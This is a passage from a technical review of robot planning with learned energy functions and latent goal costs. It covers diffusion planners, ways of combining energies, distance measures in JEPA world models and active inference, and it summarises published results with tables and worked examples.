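The weight w amplifies whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories from ordinary ones. This is a known flaw when the dynamics are random, because some of the high returns in the recordings came from luck, and the planner copies the actions that happened to precede those lucky outcomes. Another descendant, UniPi, plans by generating a video of the task being done, given the current camera image and a written instruction. A small inverse dynamics model then turns successive frames into actions. The instruction serves as the goal term, and its meaning is whatever the video model has learned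 to associate with those words.

### Planning as Descent

*Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) removes the handwritten distance by making the goal an input to the energy. An encoder turns each state into 128 numbers. The energy takes in 80 encoded future states at once, along with the recent past, a goal state, and a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far into the plan the robot should reach the goal.

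Training needs recorded trajectories but no rewards. The procedure takes a trajectory, treats one of its later states as the goal, and adds noise to the encoded future. It then refines the noisy future with two steps of gradient descent on the energy. After each step, a small network called the projector moves the result back towards encodings that real states could have produced. The loss is the distance between the refined future and the recorded one.

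Planning repeats those two steps. The planner starts 768 futures from pure noise, each with a random arrival time. It refines them all and keeps the five with the lowest energy. It then picks one of the five, slightly favoring early arrival, executes a single action and starts again.

Vélez García and colleagues tested the planner on a task from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals using only fixed recordings. A simulated arm had to move a cube to a target position. Trained on narrow expert recordings, the planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while the best competitor, a value-learning method called GCIQL, reached 68 per cent. This advantage disappeared on noisy, badly executed recordings with much wider coverage, where the planner reached 98 per cent and GCIQL 99. The competitors' figures come from the benchmark, where those methods had five times as many training updates as the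 planner.

Training on the noisy recordings also led to quicker plans, averaging 63 steps over successful runs, against 78 with the expert recordings. The expert-trained version depended heavily on constant replanning. When the robot carried out four steps before planning again, the expert-trained version's success rate fell to 64 per cent, while the version trained on noisy data succeeded 90 per cent of the time. At sixteen steps, the expert-trained version's rate was down to 10 per cent.

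The paper credits these results to learning to verify trajectories instead of generating them, but the evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence that the planner works. The loss compares refined futures with recorded ones, so it trains the slopes of the energy and does not directly train it to score one finished plan below another. The planner ranks candidates by energy only at the end, and this ranking hardly mattered, since choosing from the best one, the best five or the best hundred of the 768 candidates gave indistinguishable results. Removing the projector reduced success on the noisy data from 98 per cent to 50, because descent pushed the encoded states to places that matched no real state.

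All of this concerns one cube, in simulation, with exact positions in place of camera images.

### And, or, not

Energies are convenient to combine. Suppose E_A is 0 for plans in some set A and 10 for every other plan, and E_B does the same for B. Dai and Du give three rules:

- A and B: E_A + E_B
- A or B: −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B))
- B but not A: E_B − E_A + 10

| The plan belongs to | E_A | E_B | A and B | A or B | B but not A |
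|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 10 |
| A only | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 20 |
| B only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 20 | 9.31 | 10 |

In each of the last three columns, the plans that satisfy the rule have an energy of about zero, and all other plans have far higher energies. The formula for "or" is a soft minimum, which is never more than log 2, or about 0.69, below the smaller of the two energies.

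Learned energies are graded rather than all-or-nothing, so the rules for combining them act on probabilities. Adding energies multiplies their distributions, taking the soft minimum mixes them, and subtracting divides one by the other. Adding a constant to either energy doesn't change the distribution given by their sum, but it does change the mixture given by their soft minimum. For example, adding 5 to E_A makes plans from A about 150 times rarer in the mixture relative to plans from the other distribution.

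Subtracting energies carries a different risk, because a planner can minimise E_B − αE_A by driving E_A up, and a learned energy may rise without limit far from its data. For two bell curves with the same centre and widths σ_A and σ_B, E_B − αE_A has a minimum only if ασ_B² < σ_A², so A, the distribution to avoid, must be broad compared with B, the one to keep. This is awkward in practice because the thing to avoid is often narrow, like a laptop.

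Using a separate energy for each condition reduces what training has to cover. If a task has five conditions with four possible settings each, a single model needs examples from enough of the 1,024 combinations, while separate energies need to cover only the 20 individual settings. Added together, they can in principle produce combinations that appear nowhere in the recordings.

### More obstacles than in training

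Roboticists were adding energies together long before anyone learned them from data. In the classical potential method, one handwritten term pulls the robot towards the goal, another pushes it away from each obstacle, and the robot moves in the direction that lowers the total. A new obstacle can be handled by adding a term, but the robot can get stuck in pockets where every small move raises the total. *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared such a method with a learned diffusion energy in simulated mazes with concave obstacles, which create these pockets. The handwritten potentials succeeded 28 per cent of the time and the learned energy every time. BIT*, a classical planner that samples paths and uses no learning, also solved every maze, but took 0.45 seconds on average, compared with 0.15 for the learned energy.

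Their model takes the obstacles as an input, and it trained on mazes with a fixed number of them. To handle more, the planner evaluates the same model on overlapping groups and adds the results. A model trained with four obstacles can face six if one copy sees the first four and another sees the last four:

E(τ) = E(τ | o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄) + E(τ | o₃, o₄, o₅, o₆)

A model trained with six obstacles planned routes among as many as eleven this way, without retraining. The team also added a model of fixed obstacles to a model of moving ones. Using recordings of real streets, they planned a path through ten pedestrians by combining two groups of five. The computation grows in proportion to the number of energies added.

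Low energy did not guarantee a clear path. With two robot arms working side by side, fourteen joints in total, only 47 per cent of the first plans succeeded. The planner then added noise to each failed plan, denoised it, and replaced the sections that had collided. Up to ten rounds of this raised success to about 81 per cent. The repair relies on a collision checker, a handwritten test of whether two shapes overlap. *Real-Time Adaptive Motion Planning via Point Cloud-Guided, Energy-Based Diffusion and Potential Fields* (2025) brings back handwritten potentials and combines them with a learned diffusion energy to deal with both fixed and moving obstacles.

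The same rule works where actions are discrete and there is no slope to follow. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization*, start from a masked sequence model, the kind that learns language by filling in blanked-out words. Theirs fills in blanked-out actions. The energy of a plan is

E(τ) = − Σ log p(aₜ | the past, and all the other planned actions)

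which is low when every action fits the rest. The planner begins with a blank plan, then keeps erasing an action or several and drawing replacements from the model. Early actions can change to suit later ones, which a model that writes its plan from left to right cannot arrange. In the largest of the maze tasks on which they compared methods, the planner reached the target 42.5 per cent of the time, against 30.5 for the best alternative.

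Chen and colleagues then added lava to a grid world that had none during training. They wrote one extra energy, large for a next step into lava and zero otherwise, and added it to the learned one. The success rate was 92, 64.5 and 54.5 per cent on three settings of increasing difficulty. The strongest competitor reached 90.5, 52 and 44 per cent when the team removed any action that led straight into lava, so adding the energies was barely better than filtering actions on the easiest setting.

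Combining two learned planners gave a clearer result. The team added a planner trained to cross mazes to one trained to pick up objects in a single room, then tested the combination on picking up an object in a maze. It succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 and 11.5 per cent for the alternatives.

These energies are low for plans that resemble the demonstrations. The demonstrations were optimal in the grid worlds, but those for four Atari games came from a player that was still learning, and ranged from poor to good. Low energy correlated with high reward in Breakout and Pong, but the relation was not obvious in Qbert or Seaquest.

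### Learned terms among handwritten ones

Urain and colleagues add a learned energy as a term in a conventional cost. The first problem they faced was that contrastive training tends to produce an energy that is low and flat near the demonstrations and high and flat everywhere else, with a sharp boundary between the two. A gradient-based planner that starts in the high region has no slope to follow. The denoising loss mentioned in the previous section makes the energy slope down towards the demonstrations from further away.

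In their navigation test, a robot on a plane had to reach a goal past three obstacles with known positions but unknown shapes. The planner added a learned energy for the obstacles to handwritten terms for the start, the goal and smoothness. After 50 rounds of optimisation, its success rate was 0.877, compared with 0.04 for behavioural cloning, in which a network imitated the demonstrations by outputting a velocity directly.

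That comparison overstates what the learned energy contributed. Before any optimisation, when the paths came only from the handwritten terms, the success rate was already 0.556, because smooth paths aimed at the goal missed the obstacles more than half the time. The cloned network had no such help. The rise from 0.556 to 0.877 is a fairer measure of what the energy added. Most of that rise didn't require demonstrations, since an energy trained on random collision-free points, of the kind a depth sensor could supply, reached 0.852.

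In a pouring task, a robot had to carry a glass to a pot, pour, and return. Handwritten costs favored smooth motion, avoiding obstacles, keeping the glass upright on the way, and pouring inside the pot. The learned energy came from 500 demonstrations, which the team generated with handwritten controllers. Without obstacles, the handwritten costs alone succeeded nearly every time, and adding the learned energy helped slightly. With obstacles, the learned energy clearly helped, and the smoothed version helped more than the unsmoothed one.

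The optimiser gave the learned energy a large weight at first and reduced it as it refined the plan, so the handwritten costs ultimately determined what counted as a good pour. The learned energy mainly helped start the search in a sensible region. This use is more modest than replacing the specification and easier to trust, because a mistake in the learned energy leaves most of the specification intact.

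### When the sum is wrong

Two learned energies often share a prior, and adding them counts it twice. Return to the kitchen, where people went round the table, between the chairs and past the laptop 10, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. Suppose one energy comes from the trips with no spill and another from the trips that disturbed nobody, with these chances of each:

| Route | No spill | Nobody disturbed | Correct combination | Plain sum of the two energies |
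|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the table | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Between the chairs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Past the laptop | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Both energies already include the fact that most people walk between the chairs. The plain sum squares that habit, and it outweighs the evidence about spills. Dai and Du give the formula that avoids this:

E(τ | c₁, …, cₙ) = E(τ) + Σ [E(τ | cᵢ) − E(τ)]

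Each bracket contains only what condition cᵢ adds, so the prior counts once. The formula assumes that the conditions are independent once the trajectory is known. This holds when the trajectory determines each condition, such as whether the robot touches a given chair. Luo and colleagues add their energies directly, and note that this sum is exact if every trajectory that meets a constraint is equally likely, and approximate otherwise. In real demonstrations, some of these trajectories are more common than others, so the sum is approximate.

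Scale is a more ordinary problem. Energies from separate training runs have no common unit, so someone must choose the weights in w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, and each weight acts like an inverse temperature on its term. Combining even two learned energies therefore brings back the weight-tuning that made handwritten cost functions laborious. Some energies, such as those trained only to keep good examples a fixed margin below bad ones, are not log-probabilities. A planner can still minimise their sum, but the sum no longer describes a distribution.

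Adding energies also requires each one to be accurate on the rare trajectories that satisfy both, because their sum is lowest there. Each energy can be excellent on typical trajectories and still be poor on these. In a maze with eleven obstacles, for example, the only open route may be a detour that almost no training plan took around any six of them. The planner then relies on both copies of the model in a region where neither had much training data. Such regions are also hard to find, because they are small and far from the trajectories to which each model alone assigns low energy.

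Diffusion models add another complication because they learn slopes for blurred distributions, and multiplying two distributions and then blurring the product gives a different result from blurring each one first. Suppose two models each represent a robot's position as a bell curve with variance 1 around the same point. Their product has variance 1/2, and blurring it with noise of variance 1 raises that to 1.5. If each model is blurred first, each has variance 2, and their product has variance 1. A planner that adds the two slopes at this noise level therefore follows a distribution that is too narrow. The discrepancy vanishes as the noise goes to zero, but by then the early steps have determined which valley the plan is in. Dai and Du correct for this by running extra sampling steps on the summed energies at each noise level. Most diffusion planners skip these steps, so their results are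 approximate.

### Lower energy, worse answers

Planning with even a single energy can go wrong when low energy does not correspond to success. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) applies the method to small reasoning problems. An encoder turns a problem into a list of numbers, gradient descent searches for a low-energy sequence of such lists, and a decoder converts the last list into an answer. One task is to find true-or-false values for five variables that satisfy a logical formula of three to ten clauses.

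Decoding the encoder's output without any search satisfied about 95 per cent of the clauses. Searching first reduced this to about 56 per cent, even though the energy fell steadily on every formula plotted. If each clause involves three different variables, random guessing satisfies 87.5 per cent of clauses on average, so the search did considerably worse than guessing.

Johansson mainly blames a mismatch between training and use. The decoder was trained only on the encoder's outputs, but the search gave it points from elsewhere. The energy was a second cause. It was trained to separate reference trajectories from perturbed ones, with no information about whether the decoded answer was right, and it was only weakly related to correctness across the test problems. The searches also tended to end in the same small region whatever the formula.

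The starting point may matter too. Only the first list in the sequence starts as the encoder's output. The last list, which the decoder reads, starts as random noise near zero, so any information it holds about the problem has to come from the search. In one of the paper's plots, the share of satisfied clauses stays flat over 200 steps while the energy falls. That would fit a search that never supplied the missing information better than one that gradually spoiled a good answer.

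The results on the other two tasks were also weak. On arithmetic, the energy was almost flat, and its correlation with the size of the error was 0.073. On finding shortest paths, the energy fell smoothly, but accuracy was between 0 and 3 per cent with or without the search.

Johansson proposes training the decoder on the search's outputs as well, and penalising the search for moving far from the encoder's output. The paper describes experiments to test both but gives no results for them. *Planning as Descent* successfully uses similar fixes. It trains on the same descent steps that it plans with, and it uses the projector to keep the result near real states. Its drop to 50 per cent without the projector suggests that at least the second fix addresses a real problem.

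## Distance to a goal in a learned representation

Du and colleagues learned which transitions are possible but kept a handwritten goal term, the squared distance between two states. That works when a state is a list of positions. When it is a camera image, the planner needs some other way to measure how far one image is from another. A common answer is to compare the lists of numbers that the world model's encoder produces for the two images, known as their representations (or latents). The cost of a plan is then

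C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where z_g is the representation of a picture of the goal and ẑ_H is the representation that the world model predicts after H actions. This is a latent goal cost.

Many of these world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the representation of the next image without reconstructing its pixels. Yann LeCun proposed them as part of a larger design (see "Keeping part of the cost hand-written"). *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps an existing image encoder fixed and trains only a predictor on top of it. V-JEPA 2-AC, from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), does the same with a video encoder and 62 hours of robot recordings. LeWM, the model in *LeWorldModel*, trains a small encoder and a predictor together. With joint training, a model could predict perfectly by giving every image the same representation, so LeWM adds a second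 loss term that keeps the representations spread out. All three models train without rewards and search with CEM.

### One planning call

V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm from a single camera. One planning call goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal picture into about 360,000 numbers each.
2. CEM draws its candidate action sequences. Each action changes the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The planner limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones are unusual in the training data.
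3. For each sequence, the predictor starts from the current representation and the gripper's pose, and predicts one action at a time.
4. The planner adds up the absolute differences between the final predicted representation and the goal's. The sum is the energy.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the arm executes the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new frame, and the next call begins.

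In three reaching tests in laboratories that were not in the training data, the gripper got within 4 centimetres of its goal. When the team plotted the energy for different first movements in one of these tests, the surface was fairly smooth and its lowest point was close to the correct movement.

### What a picture of the goal leaves out

The designer no longer writes a distance formula, a map of the obstacles or the weights between cost terms, and a new task needs only a new goal image. The distance still involves trade-offs, but nobody has chosen them, because all 360,000 numbers in the representation count equally. How much the cup's position matters compared with the light from the window depends on how the encoder happens to represent each.

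Suppose the robot with the coffee gets a photograph of the cup on the right table as its goal. The photograph covers only what the camera sees at the end, so coffee spilled in the next room or a laptop knocked to the floor outside the frame adds nothing to the cost. The path itself adds nothing either, because the cost depends only on the final prediction.

The photograph also includes details irrelevant to the task, such as a half-drawn curtain or the exact angle of the gripper, and the planner can lower its cost by matching them. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that an encoder trained only to reconstruct images may preserve irrelevant detail, and that training it to predict rewards keeps more of what planning needs. But these models were meant to work without rewards.

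For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2 used three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished task. The planner pursued the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Choosing these images and timings means specifying part of the task by hand again.

### Near in the representation, far in the world

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests LeWM in TwoRoom, a simulated world with a point-like agent and two rooms joined by a doorway. LeWM's success rate fell from 91 per cent for goals 25 steps away to 27 per cent for goals 75 steps away, even though TwoRoom should be easy because only the agent's position changes from one image to the next.

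To find out why, they placed the agent at every point of a fine grid and mapped the cost. The map showed the expected valley around the goal. In the example they analysed most closely, the cost had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true path length within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. The map also showed valleys far from the goal, and in every failed run the agent got stuck far from the goal.

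Such false low-cost basins can arise when the representation bends like a horseshoe. Suppose the positions along a corridor are represented as points on most of a circle of radius 1, with the goal at one end. The straight-line distance to the goal is 1 both a sixth of the way round the circle and five sixths of the way round, but the agent must travel 1.05 units along the curve from the first point and 5.24 from the second. If the cost is the straight-line distance, an agent more than halfway round the circle lowers its cost by moving towards the wrong end of the corridor.

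Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured this pattern in a separately trained copy of LeWM, using pairs of positions in TwoRoom:

| True distance between the positions | Average distance between their representations |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

With goals 100 steps away, 26 of the 37 failed runs ended farther from the goal than they began. The world model's predictions were not the main problem. Their error 75 steps ahead was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner used predictions up to 25 steps ahead. The encoder had also preserved the agent's position, which a linear formula recovered from the representation almost exactly.

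Prediction matters more for robot arms. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), the weaker models' goal distances tracked the gripper's true distance from its goal less well than Slot-JEPA's did, even when computed from real observations. But replacing the predictor in one of those models, while keeping its representation and distance measure, raised its success rate from 35 to 58 per cent.

Distance to a goal can be a poor guide for planning even in a perfect representation. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the real simulator as its world model and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead and, over sixteen manipulation tasks, succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the target was five steps away and 41 per cent when it was twenty steps away. The hand sometimes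 has to move away from the target first to get into position for a grasp, and when the target is far off, good and bad plans often end at about the same distance from it.

When goals were distant, replanning from a learned model's short predictions succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes. Predicting as far as the goal raised that to 47 per cent, and supplying nearby subgoals raised it to 76 per cent. The subgoals came from an expert demonstration of the same episode, so this last result depended on an existing solution to the task.

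### Shortest paths through the training data

You et al. kept LeWM's encoder and predictor and changed only the distance. To build their neighbour-graph cost, they encode a sample of the training images and link two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of a link is the straight-line distance, which is reliable at short range. To score a plan, the planner links the predicted representation and the goal to their four nearest points on the graph and finds the shortest route between them. If the two are already neighbours, it uses the straight-line distance. In the horseshoe, the route has to follow the curve.

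These are the success rates for the farthest goals. The last two columns come from a smaller test in which the simulator replaced the learned predictor.

| Task | Steps to goal | Straight line | Graph | Straight line, perfect predictions | Graph, perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 100 | 81% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
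| Cube, an arm moving a cube | 100 | 35% | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T, pushing a T-shaped block | 100 | 13% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

The graph adds at most 7 per cent to the time for one CEM search. Giving the straight-line planner four times as many candidates improved it by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The gain could also have come from the graph's penalty on predictions far from any training image, which might have blocked plans that reach the goal only in the model's prediction (see "Plans that exploit errors in the predicted future"). You and colleagues tested this by keeping the penalty but measuring straight-line distances between the graph's points. Success in TwoRoom was then only 41 per cent, so most of the gain came from measuring distance along the graph's routes.

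Cube and Push-T remain far from solved, even with perfect predictions. You et al. suspect that contact is the cause. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but can't lift it. The graph's links also run both ways, even though some changes are hard to undo. All the starts and goals came from episodes used to train the world model, so the results don't show how well the graph would work in an unfamiliar room.

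### Teaching the distance to count steps

Other researchers train the distance itself. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, shape the encoder so that distance approximates the number of steps to the goal. They define V(s, g) = −‖z_s − z_g‖ and train it towards

V(s, g) ≈ −1 + γV(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state in a recording and γ is slightly below 1. Each step away from the goal thus costs 1. The loss gives extra weight to transitions that turn out better than V predicted, so V leans towards the best behaviour in the data. In a random environment it also leans towards lucky outcomes, as Decision Diffuser does.

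They also tried a quasi-distance, which can differ between the way there and the way back. The planner was MPPI, and the table gives its success rates in a room divided by a wall and in unfamiliar mazes:

| What the encoder learned from | Wall, short steps | Wall, long steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Value, as a distance | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Value, as a quasi-distance | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

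The ordinary value distance did not help in the maze, though with 80 test cases the gap between 0.54 and 0.49 is only about four mazes. The paper predicts that the method will be weakest far from the goal. One reason is the factor γ. If γ were 0.98, moving one step closer to the goal would change V by about 0.8 from ten steps away, but by only 0.13 from a hundred steps away.

Singh's remedy leaves the encoder fixed and trains a small network on recordings to predict how many steps separate two frames. The planner uses this prediction as the cost. For goals 100 steps away in TwoRoom, this raised the success rate from 26 to 98 per cent. A cost based on the agent's decoded position reached 88 per cent, although it measured spatial distance far more accurately. The wall seems to explain the difference. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the step-based cost was on average 24 per cent higher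 when the wall stood between them, while the original squared distance was 4 per cent lower.

On the released LeWM weights, the order reversed. The decoded position reached 70 per cent, the step counter 34 and plain distance 14. That model's predictions drift further from real representations, and the step counter, a nonlinear network, performed poorly on the drifted predictions. Training it on predicted representations as well reduced its errors, but it still did worse than the decoded position. Johansson's decoder had a similar weakness.

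### Progress has a direction

*Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a step-counting cost together with LeWM's encoder and predictor. The cost is trained to equal the number of steps from an earlier frame to a later one in the same recording, and to be at least a fixed margin for frames from different recordings. It has a symmetric part and a directed part, so the cost from A to B can be higher than the cost from B to A.

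The directed cost succeeded every time in TwoRoom. On Push-T it succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for plain distance on the same trained model. The directed cost was still better at ranking pairs of frames by the number of steps between them, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.79. Most of its failures came after the pusher had touched the block. It failed this way in about 14 of 50 episodes, compared with 6 for plain distance. Plain distance seems to preserve fine details of position that matter during contact. Using the directed cost far from the block and plain distance near it raised the success rate to only 78 per cent.

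Bai and Xiong therefore use the directed cost for Two-Room and Reacher, and plain distance for Push-T and Cube. Somebody has to know which kind of task it is to choose the right cost. The training still helped on Push-T and Cube, most clearly on Cube, where success using plain distance rose from 68 per cent without the training to 82 per cent with it.

### Scoring the whole path

A cost that depends only on the endpoint is the same for a safe route and a dangerous one that end at the same point. *Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned cost for the entire predicted path. At each step, a small network takes in the current representation, its change since the last step, its difference from the goal and the step's position in the plan. The path's cost is the average of the network's outputs.

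Training uses the pairwise comparisons of the Bradley-Terry model, with no human judge. The model is trained to assign an expert recording a lower cost than the same recording paired with the wrong goal, a copy with noise added to its middle, or a failed attempt by the model's own planner. This training lowers the cost of paths that resemble the expert's. Protecting the laptop would lower the cost only if it happened to separate the good examples from the bad.

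| Task | LeWM in Bai and Xiong's tests | Progress-JEPA | LeWM in Huang and colleagues' comparison | Traj-LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97.4% | 100% | 87% | 94% |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 97.0% | 86% | 93% |
| Push-T | 83.6% | 86.0% | 96% | 99% |
| Cube | 68.0% | 82.2% | 74% | 88% |

The two LeWM columns differ by 6 to 12 points, about as much as most of the improvements, so the table can't show which method is better. Huang and colleagues' figures for LeWM match its published results, whereas Bai and Xiong ran it themselves under their own test conditions. Ordinary LeWM did better in Two-Room in Bai and Xiong's tests than Traj-LeWM did in Huang and colleagues' study.

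The path cost works best as a supplement to endpoint distance. On the same trained model, the path cost alone averaged 80 per cent over the four tasks, endpoint distance alone averaged 89, and the two together averaged 93.5. The weight between them differs from task to task, so the combined cost still needs some of the tuning that a goal picture was supposed to remove. On a real arm, Traj-LeWM succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and LeWM in 10, a result the paper calls preliminary.

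### Learning outwards from the goal

Since plain distance works near the goal, a planner can start there and use its successful runs to learn a cost that works farther away. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) keeps the encoder and world model fixed and adds a small network, the adapter, that transforms the state and goal representations before the planner compares them. The planner first attempts goals from nearby starting points. Later frames in a successful run should generally be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so the adapter learns to give them a lower cost. The starting points then move farther from the goal, and the planner uses the improved cost in the next round.

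Success rose from 54 to 98 per cent in DotWall, another pair of rooms with a doorway, and from 82 to 96 per cent in a U-shaped maze. Each test had 50 cases, with goals the adapter had not been trained on. The improvement came from cases that needed a detour. When the goal was in the other room of DotWall, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25.

When the wall and doorway were moved, the adapted cost ordered 86 per cent of pairs of positions correctly, up from 72 per cent. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test planning in the new layouts.

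The method needs a signal when the goal has been reached, so the specification still has to include a test of success. It also needs starting points all around each goal. DotWall has only two coordinates, and training there took 6,121 runs. The number of starting points needed grows quickly with each added dimension, so a robot arm with several joints is a much harder case.

### From distance to likelihood

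Plain distance compares the goal with a single predicted future. Suppose one plan ends at +1 or −1 with equal chance, another always ends at 0.5, and the goal is +1. The first plan's average outcome is 0, so its squared distance from the goal is 1, compared with 0.25 for the second plan. A planner using plain distance picks the second plan, which never reaches the goal.

S-JEPA, the model that Hu, He and colleagues (2026) present in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, measures how likely the goal is under each plan. Its predictor is a denoiser. Given the current images, a candidate plan and a noisy version of the representation that follows, it tries to restore the clean one. To score a plan a, the planner adds noise to the goal g and measures how well the network restores it:

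E(a | g) = Σₖ wₖ ⟨‖f(gₖ, k, a) − g‖²⟩

Here gₖ is the goal at noise level k, f is the restored version, wₖ is a weight, and the brackets average over noise draws. With suitable weights over all noise levels, this energy is an upper bound on −log p(g | a), up to a constant. At the highest noise level, gₖ carries no information about the goal, so the network's best output is the average future, and the energy is the plain squared distance. At lower levels, the noisy goal near +1 determines which of the first plan's two futures the network restores, and the first plan has the lower energy.

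Hu and colleagues tested this with a wall that had two identical-looking door slots, only one of them open. S-JEPA reached the goal in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for the same network using plain distance and 38 per cent for DINO-WM. When the planner could be certain which slot was open, the advantage over plain distance disappeared.

On CALVIN, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, S-JEPA completed 57 per cent of tasks from a goal picture, compared with 31 per cent for a similar model using plain distance. Given a written instruction instead, S-JEPA completed 63 per cent. On a real arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials from pictures and 94 from typed instructions, while planning with plain distance completed 60 from pictures. The S-JEPA paper's explanation for the advantage of instructions is that a picture fixes details the planner can't bring about in time. From an instruction,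 the model generates its own goal representation, which it rates as reachable from the current scene.

On the standard Push-T and Wall tests, S-JEPA did no better than DINO-WM, scoring 90 per cent on both against 92, but it was much faster, taking 50 minutes on Push-T compared with 7.7 hours. The energy also stops being useful when the goal is further away than the time span used in training. With a predictor trained to predict half a second ahead, only 0.4 per cent of alternative first movements scored better than the demonstrated one when the goal was half a second away. When the goal was two seconds away, 53 per cent did, which is no better than chance. Training the predictor on two-second spans cut this to 1.7 per cent, but it also cut the figure for plain distance to 3.1 per cent.

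## Preferred futures as priors in active inference

S-JEPA scores a plan by how likely the plan makes the goal. Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, also states a task in probabilities, but these describe what the agent expects to observe. The agent's model assigns a high probability to the outcomes the agent is supposed to reach. The agent then acts to make these predictions come true, so nominally there is no cost function.

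The neuroscientist Karl Friston first applied the idea to movement. He proposed that when a person reaches for a cup, the brain predicts how the arm will feel once the hand is on it, and the movement fulfils this prediction. In optimal control theory, by contrast, the brain looks for the movement with the lowest cost. By 2012, Friston's group had extended the idea to decisions in general. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argued that the usual theories are circular, because they define optimal behaviour as behaviour that maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They replaced value with the log-probability of the agent's observations under its own model. The negative of this quantity, −log p(o), is the surprise of an observation o.

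An agent of this kind has a deliberately biased model of its future. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) compares the agent to a "crooked scientist" who arranges the evidence to fit a hypothesis. A prior preference therefore describes which outcomes are wanted, unlike the prior p₀ in the first section, which described which trajectories were plausible (see "Why a likely future is not always a wanted one").

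### Expected free energy

An agent can't measure the surprise of observations it has yet to make, so it scores each plan π by its expected free energy. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, split this into two terms:

G(π) = −⟨log P(o | C)⟩ − I(s; o)

P(o | C) is the prior preference, where C stands for what the agent wants, and the average is over the outcomes the world model predicts for the plan. The second term, I(s; o), is the information the observations are expected to provide about the hidden state s. Some versions add the information the agent would gain about its world model. The agent chooses plans with probability proportional to exp(−G/β), where β is a temperature.

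The same quantity has another form:

G(π) = KL(Q(o) ‖ P(o | C)) + ⟨H[P(o | s)]⟩

Q(o) is the predicted distribution of outcomes. The first term, the risk, is zero when the plan produces outcomes in exactly the preferred proportions. The second, the ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

### A preference of 0.9 against 0.1

Suppose the coffee robot's prior preference is 0.9 for a full cup and 0.1 for a spill. The costs are −log 0.9 = 0.105 and −log 0.1 = 2.303. The robot can take one of three routes, each with a different chance of a spill. In one version of the problem, spills are random and the robot learns nothing from them. In the other, it spills exactly when the floor is wet, so it can infer the state of the floor from whether the cup arrives full.

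| Chance of a spill | Average cost | G if spills are pure chance | G if spills reveal a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.511 |

When spills are pure chance, expected free energy equals the average cost, so the robot takes the safe route. The best route when spills are informative spills one time in ten, because this matches the preferred proportions exactly and the information gained fully offsets the average cost.

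A designer who wrote 0.9 to mean "full cups are much better" may not have wanted that. Raising the preference to 0.999 fixes the problem, because the safe route then scores 0.001 and the 10 per cent route 0.37. The sharpness of the preference thus sets how much task performance the robot will give up for information. Sajid and colleagues consider the lack of a separate exploration setting an advantage of active inference, but acknowledge that the precision of the priors plays a similar role.

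### Is it a cost under another name?

Friston and colleagues wrote that optimal control and active inference are "easily reconciled" by giving the agent prior beliefs that its states will change in ways that minimise expected cost. They aimed to fit optimal control inside active inference, not to offer a rival method. *The anatomy of choice*, by Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, similarly derives expected utility and exploration bonuses from a single prior belief, that actions bring attainable states close to desired ones.

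Sajid and colleagues write that the distinction between rewards and preferences is in one sense false, since a reward can be read as a log preference and vice versa. But they also argue that maximising reward means spending all one's time in the best state, while matching a distribution means visiting outcomes in proportion to their prior probability. The table shows when that difference matters. If outcomes carry no information, the ambiguity term cancels the benefit of matching, leaving an ordinary cost function.

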